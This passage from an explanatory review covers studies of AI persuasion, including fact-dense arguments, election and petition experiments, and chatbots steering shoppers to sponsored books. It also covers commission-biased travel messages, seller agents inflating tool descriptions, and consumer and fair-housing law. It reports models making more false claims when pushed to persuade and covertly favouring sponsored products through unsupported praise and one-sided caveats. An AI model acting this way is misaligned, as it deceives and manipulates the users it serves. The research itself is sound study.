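| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.5 |
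| Reward model choosing the replies of open-weight models | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning open-weight models on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Prompt asking for information, compared with a basic prompt | +2.29 | |
| Personalization | +0.43 | |

The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict changes of opinion. At each turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 replies and the reward model selected the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Models that companies had already trained extensively gained only 0.63 points. The reward model did not score accuracy, and neither did the outcome-only training of the sales and courtroom models.

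Personalization had surprisingly little effect on persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models each person's initial rating and reasons, and in some versions also their age, politics and other details. No method increased the persuasive effect by more than a point. Argyle and colleagues likewise found that tailored messages weren't clearly more persuasive than generic ones. These results may not carry over to housing. A political persuader has to defend the same position to everyone, but a property website can choose which features to describe based on what it knows a buyer wants, such as closets for a buyer who wants storage.

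The information prompt, which instructed the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, produced an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt, which contained only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Six other prompts used techniques such as storytelling, and the best of them beat the basic prompt by 1.37 points. Moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's values, did worse than giving the model no strategy.

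### Counting the claims

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the information prompt's success to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 such claims from more than 91,000 conversations. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the others.

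The 0.30 figure is an average slope and doesn't prove that adding a fact to a conversation will move someone by 0.30 points, because the prompts also differed in other ways. The correlation between claims and persuasion is high at 0.77, but its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. Across all conditions in the study, information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested this more directly. Frontier models competed against several groups of people, including 56 elite competitive debaters, to change opinions on ten British policy questions. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters wrote 54 words per message in about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 almost instantly.

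The researchers then made the AI write short messages at human speed. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. Participants thought its arguments were weaker and that they had learned less. Their ratings of its warmth also fell, but only about half as much. The restrictions changed more than the number of claims, but the result fits the information-density explanation well.

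In the contest with the debaters and other human persuaders, the AI won even though it used fewer words like "absolutely" than they did. This result fits less well with the idea that Claude beat paid human persuaders in the quiz experiment partly by sounding certain.

An advertisement has room for far fewer facts than a long chat, and a buyer probably wouldn't read 37 claims about a condo. The choice of facts probably matters more in an advertisement than the number.

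### The accuracy cost

A version of GPT-4o with web access rated every claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy, and 81% scored above 50, the threshold for counting as accurate. The model's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers on 198 messages. The researchers chose those messages to cover the full range of accuracy, which tends to make the correlation higher than it would be on ordinary messages.

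The prompt that persuaded best also made some models much less accurate:

| Model | Accurate claims, information prompt | Accurate claims, other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

GPT-4.5 scored quite differently in two experiments, so the exact percentages shouldn't be taken as fixed properties of the models. But the drop appears in every row.

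Hackenburg and colleagues also used machine learning to find the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, given the model, prompt and other settings. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. The accepted version of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that 30.0% of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate (29.7% in the preprint), compared with an average of 16.0%.

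The most persuasive conversations contained more false claims than the average conversation, but also more than three times as many true ones. They averaged 22.5 claims, of which roughly 16 were accurate and 7 were not. The average conversation had 5.6, of which about 5 were accurate and 1 was not.

Accuracy and persuasiveness can increase together. When researchers gave open-weight models of different sizes the same training for conversation, the larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate.

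### Are the false claims doing the work?

Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence against the natural reading of these figures, that the models persuaded people by misleading them, but neither of their two tests is conclusive.

In one test, researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to use made-up information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, and its persuasive effect fell by 0.7 points, a drop that could easily be due to chance. But the instruction hardly changed the model's behaviour. If a conversation contains ten claims, this increase amounts to one extra inaccurate claim every four conversations. Even if inaccurate claims were very persuasive, the test might not have detected the effect of so few.

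The other test compared all the conditions in each experiment. The researchers predicted the average change of opinion from the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones. Once they had accounted for the total, more inaccurate claims didn't significantly increase persuasion in any of the three experiments.

This result is compatible with false claims being about as persuasive as true ones, so it does not show that false claims have no effect. Suppose two conversations contain 20 claims each, with 2 false claims in one and 8 in the other. The test found no sign that the second would be more persuasive. But its 12 true claims and 8 false ones could still persuade better than the 12 true ones alone, because there are more claims.

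The contest with the debaters supports that interpretation. Across 13 groups of conversations, the total number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. If only accurate claims had persuaded people, their number should have explained more of the differences than the total did. Participants also seemed unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

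David Rand, one of the senior researchers on the *Science* study, said accuracy fell because a model pushed to supply a lot of facts runs out of good ones. He told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies aren't more compelling than the truth.

If that's right, grounding reduces persuasion less when more true facts are available. With the information prompt, GPT-4o made about 25 claims, of which 9 or 10 were inaccurate. At 0.30 points per claim, deleting those would reduce the persuasive effect by roughly 3 points, compared with the model's average effect of 11.8 points across all prompts. Replacing them with true claims should reduce it little or not at all. This rough calculation assumes that each claim causes its share of the effect, but it supports replacing false claims, as PersuaBot does, over deleting them.

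A shortage of supporting facts may also explain why the truth constraint made GPT-4o less persuasive mainly when it promoted conspiracy theories. Similarly, a seller would gain little by inventing a selling point for a home that already has plenty, but would have more reason to invent one for a home with only two or three.

### Voters in three countries

Elections are a harder test, because many voters already have firm opinions about the candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the American experiment, in which 2,306 people said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then each talked with a model that supported one of the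 two. The researchers told the models to be respectful and rely on facts.

Czarnek told Science in Poland that, in conversations about policy, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. These shifts are small on a 100-point scale, but they are roughly four times the effect of traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

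Effects were larger in the other two countries. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports shifts of up to 10 points among opposition supporters in Canada and Poland. About one in ten people there also changed their answer when asked how they would vote if the election were held that day. These were stated intentions, and the researchers did not track how people actually voted.

Discussing policy was more persuasive than discussing the candidates' personalities, in line with the findings on information density. In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing candidates. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary, Vargiu and Nai point to imbalances in the models' knowledge, which an instruction to be truthful doesn't remove.

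In the American experiment, the model that made less accurate claims also had the smaller effect. This doesn't support the idea that false claims are especially persuasive, but the comparison is weak evidence because the two candidates differed in so many other ways.

The uneven accuracy is more relevant to advertising. A model told to "use facts" will take them from its training data, which probably covers some neighbourhoods better than others. It might describe Lincoln Park accurately but invent a farmers' market for a suburb that the data barely mentions. Checking the text against a record of each home would apply the same standard to both places.

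Readers' suspicion can also limit persuasion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics under instructions not to fabricate evidence. It was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. Home buyers may likewise discount even the true claims in an advertisement because they know it is written for the seller.

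### From opinions to signatures

Changing someone's opinion doesn't necessarily get them to act. In two experiments with 14,779 participants in the UK, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*) asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and facial recognition. To sign, people had to go to a separate page and enter their name and email address. The AI models had instructions to persuade without revealing that aim.

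A conversation raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These are large effects for chats that lasted seven minutes on average, although signing takes very little effort and the participants were already being paid for their time.

The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight strategies:

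| Strategy | Increase in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All the strategies together, with the model choosing among them | 23.7 |
| Helping the person plan when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Asking for a series of growing commitments | 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

The other four fell between the top and bottom rows. Facts about the issue ranked among the best strategies for changing opinions but last for signatures.

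The researchers found no significant correlation between a method's effect on opinions and its effect on signing, but with only 15 conditions to compare in the first experiment and 8 in the second, they could have missed a moderate one. The effects plausibly differ because they occurred mostly in different groups. Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did and who may have needed encouragement to sign rather than more facts.

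This is fairly good news for grounded persuasion. Facts alone had about two-thirds of the best strategy's effect, and helping someone make a plan doesn't require false claims. An advertisement could give the condo's real attributes and then suggest a time for a viewing. Some of the other strategies are harder to defend. In one, the model had people imagine how much they would regret not signing, which pressures them without telling them anything about the petition.

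### Persuasion in everyday conversations

All these models were instructed to persuade. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, studied what models do without such instructions. They simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, starting from questions that people had posted on Reddit about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge. For comparison, they told the models to be persuasive in some conditions.

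Without instructions to persuade, all but three of the models' 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human answers on Reddit. The models mostly relied on logic, which appeared in 68.9% of their replies and 22.6% of the human ones. Conversations about mental health contained much more encouragement.

The figure of almost 100% depends on a very broad definition of a persuasive technique. An appeal to logic counts as one, so nearly any answer that gives reasons will qualify. Poungpeth and colleagues note that finding a technique in a message doesn't show that the message is persuasive. No real person's opinion could change in the study, because a language model played the user. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did the labelling and was also one of the five under study.

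When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, the models used even more logic and framing, but the share of replies that encouraged users to reflect for themselves fell by 17.6 percentage points, to 3.7%. A model told to persuade may leave people less room to disagree, even if every fact it gives is true.

Conversational style can also make false information more believable. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people tried what they thought was a new AI health assistant. It gave them false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People who used a highly conversational version found the information more credible than those who used a less conversational one.

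Liao and Sundar also tested ways for people to check the answer. A small warning icon made no difference on its own. Nearly half of the participants who were offered a button to verify the information clicked it, and trust fell only among those who did. People who choose to click may be more sceptical to begin with, which would make an optional button look more effective than it is.

A property website could link each claim in an advertisement to the record entry that supports it. Half the readers might never click the links, so the text would still need checking before publication. But a buyer who clicked on the claim that there is no rent to pay would at least find the $389 fee.

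### Reasons to expect smaller effects

The effects fade. In the first of the experiments in *Science*, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the contest with the debaters, the researchers tried to survey people again after five to ten months. Among those they reached, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

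Notably, a single conversation still had some effect after most of a year. But a campaign wanting a 10-point shift on election day would have to talk to people shortly beforehand, or repeatedly. Fading matters less to someone selling a home, who only needs the effect to last until the viewing.

A bigger doubt is whether people would choose to discuss a subject like public-sector pay with a chatbot outside a paid study. In the *Science* experiments, participants could leave after two turns without losing their fee and stayed for seven on average, so they probably didn't find it too tedious. But they had already signed up for paid surveys and agreed to take part in a study about politics, which is different from starting such a conversation on their own.

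Reach can matter more than persuasiveness. If 2% of voters talked to a chatbot that moved them by 10 points, the average shift across all voters would be 0.2 points. Doubling the number of people who talk to the chatbot would raise that average as much as doubling its effect on each person, and would probably be easier.

However, hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week without being paid to, sometimes about politics. Those conversations aren't usually attempts to win votes. The experiments can't show how much opinion would change if a company or government secretly made a popular chatbot argue for one side.

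## Effects on purchases, and the law on sales claims

A company has more reason to secretly bias a chatbot in shopping than in politics, because sellers will pay for recommendations. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how well this would work by having 2,012 American e-book readers choose a Kindle book from a catalogue of 5,495, priced at $7.40 on average.

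Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest chatted with one of five AI models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it received the five closest matches, one of which the researchers' program had randomly marked as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse on average than the others, and people choosing at random would pick one 20% of the time.

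| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, with instructions to persuade, "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

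In the paper, chatbots told to persuade nearly tripled the rate of sponsored choices compared with search. Without that instruction, moving from search to chat made no significant difference. The instruction led about 34 more of every 100 people to choose a sponsored book, and the five models did not differ significantly from one another.

The detection score is the share of books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Most scored zero, because only 22.3% of those facing open persuasion and 14.6% of those facing hidden persuasion reported any bias. Those who did notice bias usually named the right books.

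### What the labels did

In the fourth condition, participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and every promoted book had a "Sponsored" label. Sponsored choices fell by 5.7 points, but this could be chance, since the published standard errors suggest the true effect could be anywhere from a 12-point reduction to a 1-point increase. The comparison is also slightly less reliable because the researchers ran the first three conditions in January 2026 and the last two in February, with new participants. Labels may help a little, but more than half of the participants still chose a sponsored book.

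The detection score of 35.1% comes from a question about bias, so someone could see the label, think the chatbot's advice was fair, and answer no. The score therefore doesn't mean that two-thirds of people missed the labels. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people registered the label without using it to judge the recommendation.

Participants could then keep their book, which typically cost $7, or swap it for $1. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, with no significant differences between conditions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models generated "genuine conviction", but a safer conclusion is that people valued the promoted books about as little as the ones they found without persuasion.

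When participants learned which books the chatbot had promoted, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion conditions, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The share fell by 1.2 points on the search page, which could be chance. People seem to mind bias more when it comes from an adviser than when it is in a list.

### Few outright lies

The researchers looked for 11 tactics in the persuasive conversations. Three language models labelled each book description, and a tactic counted only if all three agreed. The table shows how much more or less often each tactic appeared in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of other books when the chatbot was persuading openly.

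| Tactic | Sponsored minus other books (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Superlatives and emotional language | +96 |
| Linking the book to the user's tastes | +65 |
| Plausible praise that the catalogue data can't confirm | +43 |
| Citing popularity as a reason to read | +33 |
| Claims that the catalogue data contradict | +3 |
| Caveats and warnings | −55 |
| Flat, minimal descriptions | −42 |

Claims that contradict the record were rare, and steering didn't depend on them. But the third row shows that the chatbots weren't well grounded, even though they mostly weren't lying. The praise in that row is still fabrication, although some of it was probably true, since the models will have encountered many of these books in training.

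Participants' choice of a sponsored book was most closely linked to how the chatbot described the other books. They were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose the sponsored book when the chatbot attached caveats to every rival and none to the sponsored book than when it treated all the books alike. The difference was about 19 points for flat descriptions of rivals and about 12 points for appeals to the user's tastes. These are correlations, because the models chose their own tactics. Superlatives were too common for the analysis to show whether they mattered. The chatbots also wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book.

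A checker that compares each claim with the record would miss most of this. Suppose a property website's chatbot describes five condos and mentions the monthly fee for all but the sponsored one. All its claims are true, but the buyer will probably visit the wrong condo. To catch the omission, a checker has to compare the descriptions with one another, and a program could start by counting the words and caveats in each. When the models were not told to persuade, they described sponsored and other books in almost identical styles, so treating products evenly is well within their abilities.

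### Chatbot advertising in late 2026

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a trial beginning on 9 February for American adults on the Free and Go plans. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that advertising revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year by 31 August. ChatGPT had more than one billion weekly users at the time, so this was about a dollar a year per user, and OpenAI has plenty of reason to seek more.

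In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported totals of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported 20,000 advertisers in late August. It also reported that the number of countries rose from 63 to 83, but adding 26 countries to 63 gives 89.

Google has moved in the same direction with AI Mode, which answers search queries in conversation. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reported in October that Google was extending ads in AI Mode to ten more countries, promising to label them clearly, and adding them to follow-up questions in the United States. *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026) found that they have since appeared as late as the fourth follow-up. American advertisers can't opt out, and Google doesn't tell them at which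 turn their ads appeared.

Unlike the model in the book experiment, ChatGPT is supposed to keep advertisements from influencing its answers. OpenAI has promised this, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a separate system for choosing ads, in which a language model reads the conversation and nominates candidates. If that separation holds, the 61.2% figure doesn't apply to ChatGPT, and the closest result is the 26.8% for placement without persuasion. But the separation is a company policy, and the experiment suggests that a few sentences in a prompt could undo it without most users noticing.

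### Advice in real conversations

Chatbots also recommend products when no one has paid for the recommendation. In *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, Tannenbaum (2026) examined 317 conversations recorded with users' consent and found 67 episodes in which someone wanted help with a purchase. Over half were about lodging, and six were about residential property. In 52 of the 67 episodes, the assistant suggested options or places to buy, or stated a conditional preference. It never advised anyone to drop or postpone the purchase.

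No user reported a purchase, committed to one or gave up on one. The conversion rate is still unknown, because in 49 episodes the user never returned to the subject, and people who take a chatbot's advice usually have no reason to tell it what they did. The sample is small, one AI assistant did all the labelling, and Tannenbaum's company sells services to brands that want to appear in AI answers. The conversations also end in July 2025, before ChatGPT carried advertisements.

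Surveys give much higher numbers. Tannenbaum cites one from July 2026 in which about 57.5% of Americans who use AI at least occasionally had bought something on a chatbot's recommendation, and the same share had decided against a purchase because of one. Those figures count anyone to whom it has ever happened. If each shopping conversation had a 4% chance of leading to a purchase, then after 21 conversations the chance of at least one would be

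1 − (1 − 0.04)²¹ = 58%

A majority of people can therefore have bought something on a chatbot's advice even if most conversations change nothing.

### A commission on the hotel

Travel agencies earn different commissions on different hotels and flights, so they have a reason to make their chatbots favour some over others. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) proposes a way to measure how this affects purchases. A simulated traveller considers the same package twice, once after a message from a model that has been told the commission and once after a bare factual description. A fixed formula then determines whether the traveller accepts. It takes the package's value, subtracts the price and adds the effect of the message, which is capped at 5% of the traveller's budget, or $100 for someone with $2,000 to spend.

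When the model Qwen-14B read the messages, the commission message raised the acceptance rate by 7.69 percentage points, a net gain of 11 acceptances in 143 cases. With Llama-3.1-8B, the increase was 3.50 points, or 5 cases, and was statistically significant only in a larger rerun.

Liu suggests that a company could report the first result as 7.7 extra steered recommendations per 100 sessions. That would overstate the effect, because Liu chose cases in which the traveller was close to the borderline and a message could change the outcome. A warm message from a model that knew nothing about commissions might also beat the bare description used as the baseline, so the difference may reflect sales language in general. Having the same model write both messages, with the commission information removed from one, would isolate the commission's effect. No real traveller took part in either case.

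A property website could still apply the basic idea by sending a buyer's question to its chatbot twice, changing only which home is sponsored, and comparing the answers.

### When shoppers find the mistake

Seller-friendly advice does less damage if shoppers learn to distrust it. Sayyed Khawar Abbas, Hafiz Muhammad Junaid and Aseel Smerat published a study of this in the *Journal of Theoretical and Applied Electronic Commerce Research* in August 2026. *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes how 590 people from 15 European countries each read a scenario in which a shopping assistant gave a correct or an invented recommendation. Those who read the invented one felt much more strongly that the service had failed them (4.48 against 2.18).

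People whose trust fell more were also less willing to use the assistant again or buy the product. Once the researchers accounted for that change in trust, the error had no significant direct effect on either intention. These were stated intentions about an imaginary shop. People also reported their trust and intentions in the same survey, so the order of cause and effect is partly an assumption. Showing some participants, chosen at random, a notice about how the system worked didn't significantly soften their reaction to the error.

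In *AI hallucinations in tourism*, Rejón-Guardia, Molinillo and Anaya-Sánchez (2026) found that people became even less willing to follow a travel recommendation when the error had visibly bad results.

All of this concerns errors that people recognise. Analysis Group (2026), an economic consultancy, describes a review that separates three things researchers often conflate: suspecting an answer, checking it, and relying on it. Abbas and colleagues mainly measured what happens after people suspect an answer. Most of the book buyers never became suspicious, so loss of trust would not have protected them. A condo buyer will eventually see the $389 fee, but perhaps only after paying for an inspection.

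### When the shopper is a program

Some people now let an AI agent choose products for them, so sellers' text has to persuade a model. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave models pairs of matched headphones or coffee machines and added one sentence to one product's description. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, six of the added sentences each won at least 95% of choices, but on a $100 product the weakest of the six would offset a price increase of $1.60 and the strongest $21.40.

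When one product's card read "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other's read "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", the models would pay a substantial premium for the first product. The positive wording was one of the more valuable additions, but both sentences report the same fact, so grounding can't remove the advantage. The study relied mainly on GPT-4o, and newer models may be harder to sway.

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a market from ten real data tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram. Seller agents repeatedly rewrote their tools' descriptions solely to get chosen more often. Buyer agents picked a tool from the descriptions alone. The researchers had already run every tool, so they knew which ones could answer each question.

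They counted two kinds of excess claims: those missing from the sample output the seller had seen, which are failures of faithfulness, and those the tool usually failed to deliver, which are failures of accuracy. Under all five seller models, descriptions came to include more fields that the tools didn't reliably return. For four of the models, descriptions ended with at most 0.8 unsupported claims each, and buyers did about as well as before. Descriptions by Gemini 3.8 Flash ended with 4.7 unsupported claims each on Amazon and became so alike that buyers resorted to choosing by position in the list. Their success rate fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from picking at random.

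The prompt mentioned neither honesty nor exaggeration, so the differences came from the models. Buyer agents could judge the tools only by their descriptions, which makes this a harsh test. A website that checked each description against a sample of the tool's output could have stopped the worst exaggerations.

### Using a buyer's preferences for or against them

A chatbot that knows what a buyer wants can be very helpful. In the book experiment, people who chatted were more satisfied than people who searched, though no more confident that their book suited them. The benefit could be larger for homes, because a buyer can tell a chatbot about a bad knee, a piano and a limit of $350 a month in fees, and few search forms cover all three. With access to the records, the chatbot could rule out the Chicago condo before the buyer spent an afternoon visiting it. This is also persuasion by recorded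 facts, and rules that prevented it would be a mistake.

The same details help a seller. Salvi and colleagues' models regularly described a sponsored book as matching the user's tastes, although it was a random pick from the five results. The book often did match, since all five fitted the request, but the user's tastes can't explain why the sponsored one so often seemed to fit best. A seller's chatbot given the $350 limit could likewise talk about the condo's closets and leave the fee until later.

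To tell the two uses apart, it helps to ask whether the advice would change if a different seller were paying, because accuracy alone doesn't separate them. Salvi and colleagues propose keeping recommendations structurally separate from commercial aims and having the models' instructions independently audited. Consumer law already covers part of the problem.

### What the law tests

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people who are acting reasonably, about something important enough to affect their choice. The FTC judges an advertisement by its overall impression, so one that contains only true sentences can still be deceptive. If reasonable readers could take an advertisement in two ways and one is false,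 the seller is responsible for the false one. When an advertisement is aimed at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it, which could matter for personalised text.

A second policy, from 1984, requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. The evidence needed depends on the claim, the cost of getting the evidence and the harm if the claim is wrong. The rule closely resembles grounding, because a seller can break it by publishing a true claim without enough evidence.

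Vague praise that ordinary buyers don't take literally is puffery, and needs no evidence. Whether a phrase counts as puffery depends on context. In Pizza Hut's lawsuit against Papa John's, a federal appeals court decided in 2000 that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own, but became a factual claim next to advertisements comparing the companies' sauce and dough. Papa John's still won, because Pizza Hut hadn't shown that the claim affected what people bought. AI Realtor's "expansive" is therefore probably safe when it appears next to the floor area. "Among the top 2% for amenities in Chicago" is not safe, because it gives a number that needs evidence, and a prediction of what realtors would write is poor evidence for it.

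The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has similar rules. Article 6 covers presentation that deceives the average consumer even if the information is correct, and Article 12 lets courts demand proof of factual claims. Article 7 goes further on omissions than American law, under which the FTC doesn't treat every unhelpful silence as deceptive. A trader may not leave out, hide or obscure important information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, although courts must allow for limited space. That decision can be a step before the purchase. The EU's highest court ruled in 2013 that going into a shop can count, so going to a viewing probably does too.

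Britain replaced its version of these rules in April 2025 with the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. An advertisement that gives a product's features and price must now include certain information, such as the total price including compulsory charges. Leaving it out is unlawful even without proof that anyone would have chosen differently. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

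### The four condo advertisements

A regulator would probably treat the four versions as follows if a property business published them. A private owner selling one home is mostly outside these rules but is subject to the ordinary law of fraud and misrepresentation.

| Version | United States | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Lawful | Lawful |
| Persuasive and grounded | Lawful; "room to live in" is puffery | Lawful |
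| False | Deceptive, and the renovation has no evidence behind it | Misleading action |
| "No rent, no landlord" | Probably deceptive by overall impression | Probably misleading, by presentation and by omission |

The renovation claim in the false version is unlawful even if somebody did renovate the condo in 2022, because the seller had no basis for it when publishing it. The claims about the second bedroom and the $289 fee are simpler cases because they contradict the record.

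The outcome for the "no rent" version is less certain. A seller could argue that everyone knows condos have fees, and an experienced buyer might agree. The regulator would reply that the advertisement opens with monthly bills but leaves out the $389 fee. A survey asking readers what monthly costs they expect could settle much of the argument. Telling buyers about the fee at the viewing may be too late, because the FTC can object to a deceptive first contact even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. In Britain, the seller would also have to explain why a fee that every owner must pay isn't part of the total price.

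The law also applies to the conditions in the book experiment. Since 2022, EU rules have banned search results that conceal payment for a higher ranking. The FTC's policy on disguised advertising depends on whether reasonable people would recognise an advertisement as one. In the experiment, more than three-quarters of people facing unlabelled persuasion noticed no bias. A clear label would comply with the ban on concealed payment and probably resolve most of the FTC's concern, but it would not remove the effect on people's choices, because 55.5% of those who saw labels still chose a sponsored book.

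Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, looks more directly relevant. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Even the chatbot that hid its aims would probably fall outside the ban, since the harm was at most an unwanted $7 book, though the same chatbot selling mortgages might be covered. The Act's introduction also states that ordinary lawful advertising isn't manipulation in itself.

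Liu argues that rules of this kind describe the harm without giving companies a way to measure it. That is largely right for commission steering, where even the company may not know how strongly its chatbot favors products that earn a commission. It is less true of advertisements, because regulators have used consumer surveys for decades to test the overall impression an ad gives.

### What a housing advertisement may say about the buyer

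In the United States, the Fair Housing Act also restricts housing advertisements, even accurate ones. It bans any notice, statement or advertisement about a sale or rental that indicates a preference based on race, colour, religion, sex, disability, national origin or the presence of children. Courts generally judge an advertisement by how an ordinary reader would understand it.

None of the four condo advertisements breaks this rule, because they describe the home and not its ideal occupant. AI Realtor's claim that a Bronzeville condo was "perfectly situated for a single mother" is riskier because it refers to the occupant's sex and to her having children. The ban covers statements of any kind, so it isn't clearly a defence that the claim was written for a buyer who was a single mother. A writer can avoid the problem by giving the distance to the school and letting the buyer decide who the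 home suits.

Choosing who sees an advertisement can also create legal problems. In a 2019 settlement with civil-rights groups, Facebook agreed to stop letting housing advertisers target people by age, sex or postcode. In 2022 its parent company, Meta, agreed with the Justice Department to change how its software chose the audience for housing advertisements, because the software could also discriminate. A personalised listing system could raise the same issue by describing a home's schools to one group of buyers and its parking to another. A system that learns from browsing history could do this without receiving anyone's race or sex.

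### Who answers for a claim the model wrote

A business is generally responsible for the false claims it publishes, and the FTC doesn't have to prove that the business meant to deceive. Using a model to write the claims changes little. In the best-known case, from Canada, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a British Columbia tribunal rejected this and awarded Moffatt about C$800. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. So a property website that links each claim to its record shouldn't expect the link to excuse a false claim.

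The law is less settled for companies that supply writing tools. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, which offers an AI writing service, of giving its users the means to deceive. From very little input, Rytr's tool could produce detailed customer reviews containing specifics the user had never supplied. Rytr agreed to an order to stop offering the feature. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled the order, concluding that the complaint didn't establish a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Users still can't lawfully publish fake reviews.

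A property website could both make the writing tool and publish the listings. American law usually protects websites from liability for what other people post on them, but not for what they write themselves. In 2008 a federal appeals court refused that protection to Roommates.com for questions about users' sex and children that the site required them to answer. The same court later decided that fair housing law doesn't cover the choice of a roommate. If a website's model wrote that a seller's one-bedroom condo had two bedrooms, the website would have trouble arguing that the false claim was someone else's content.
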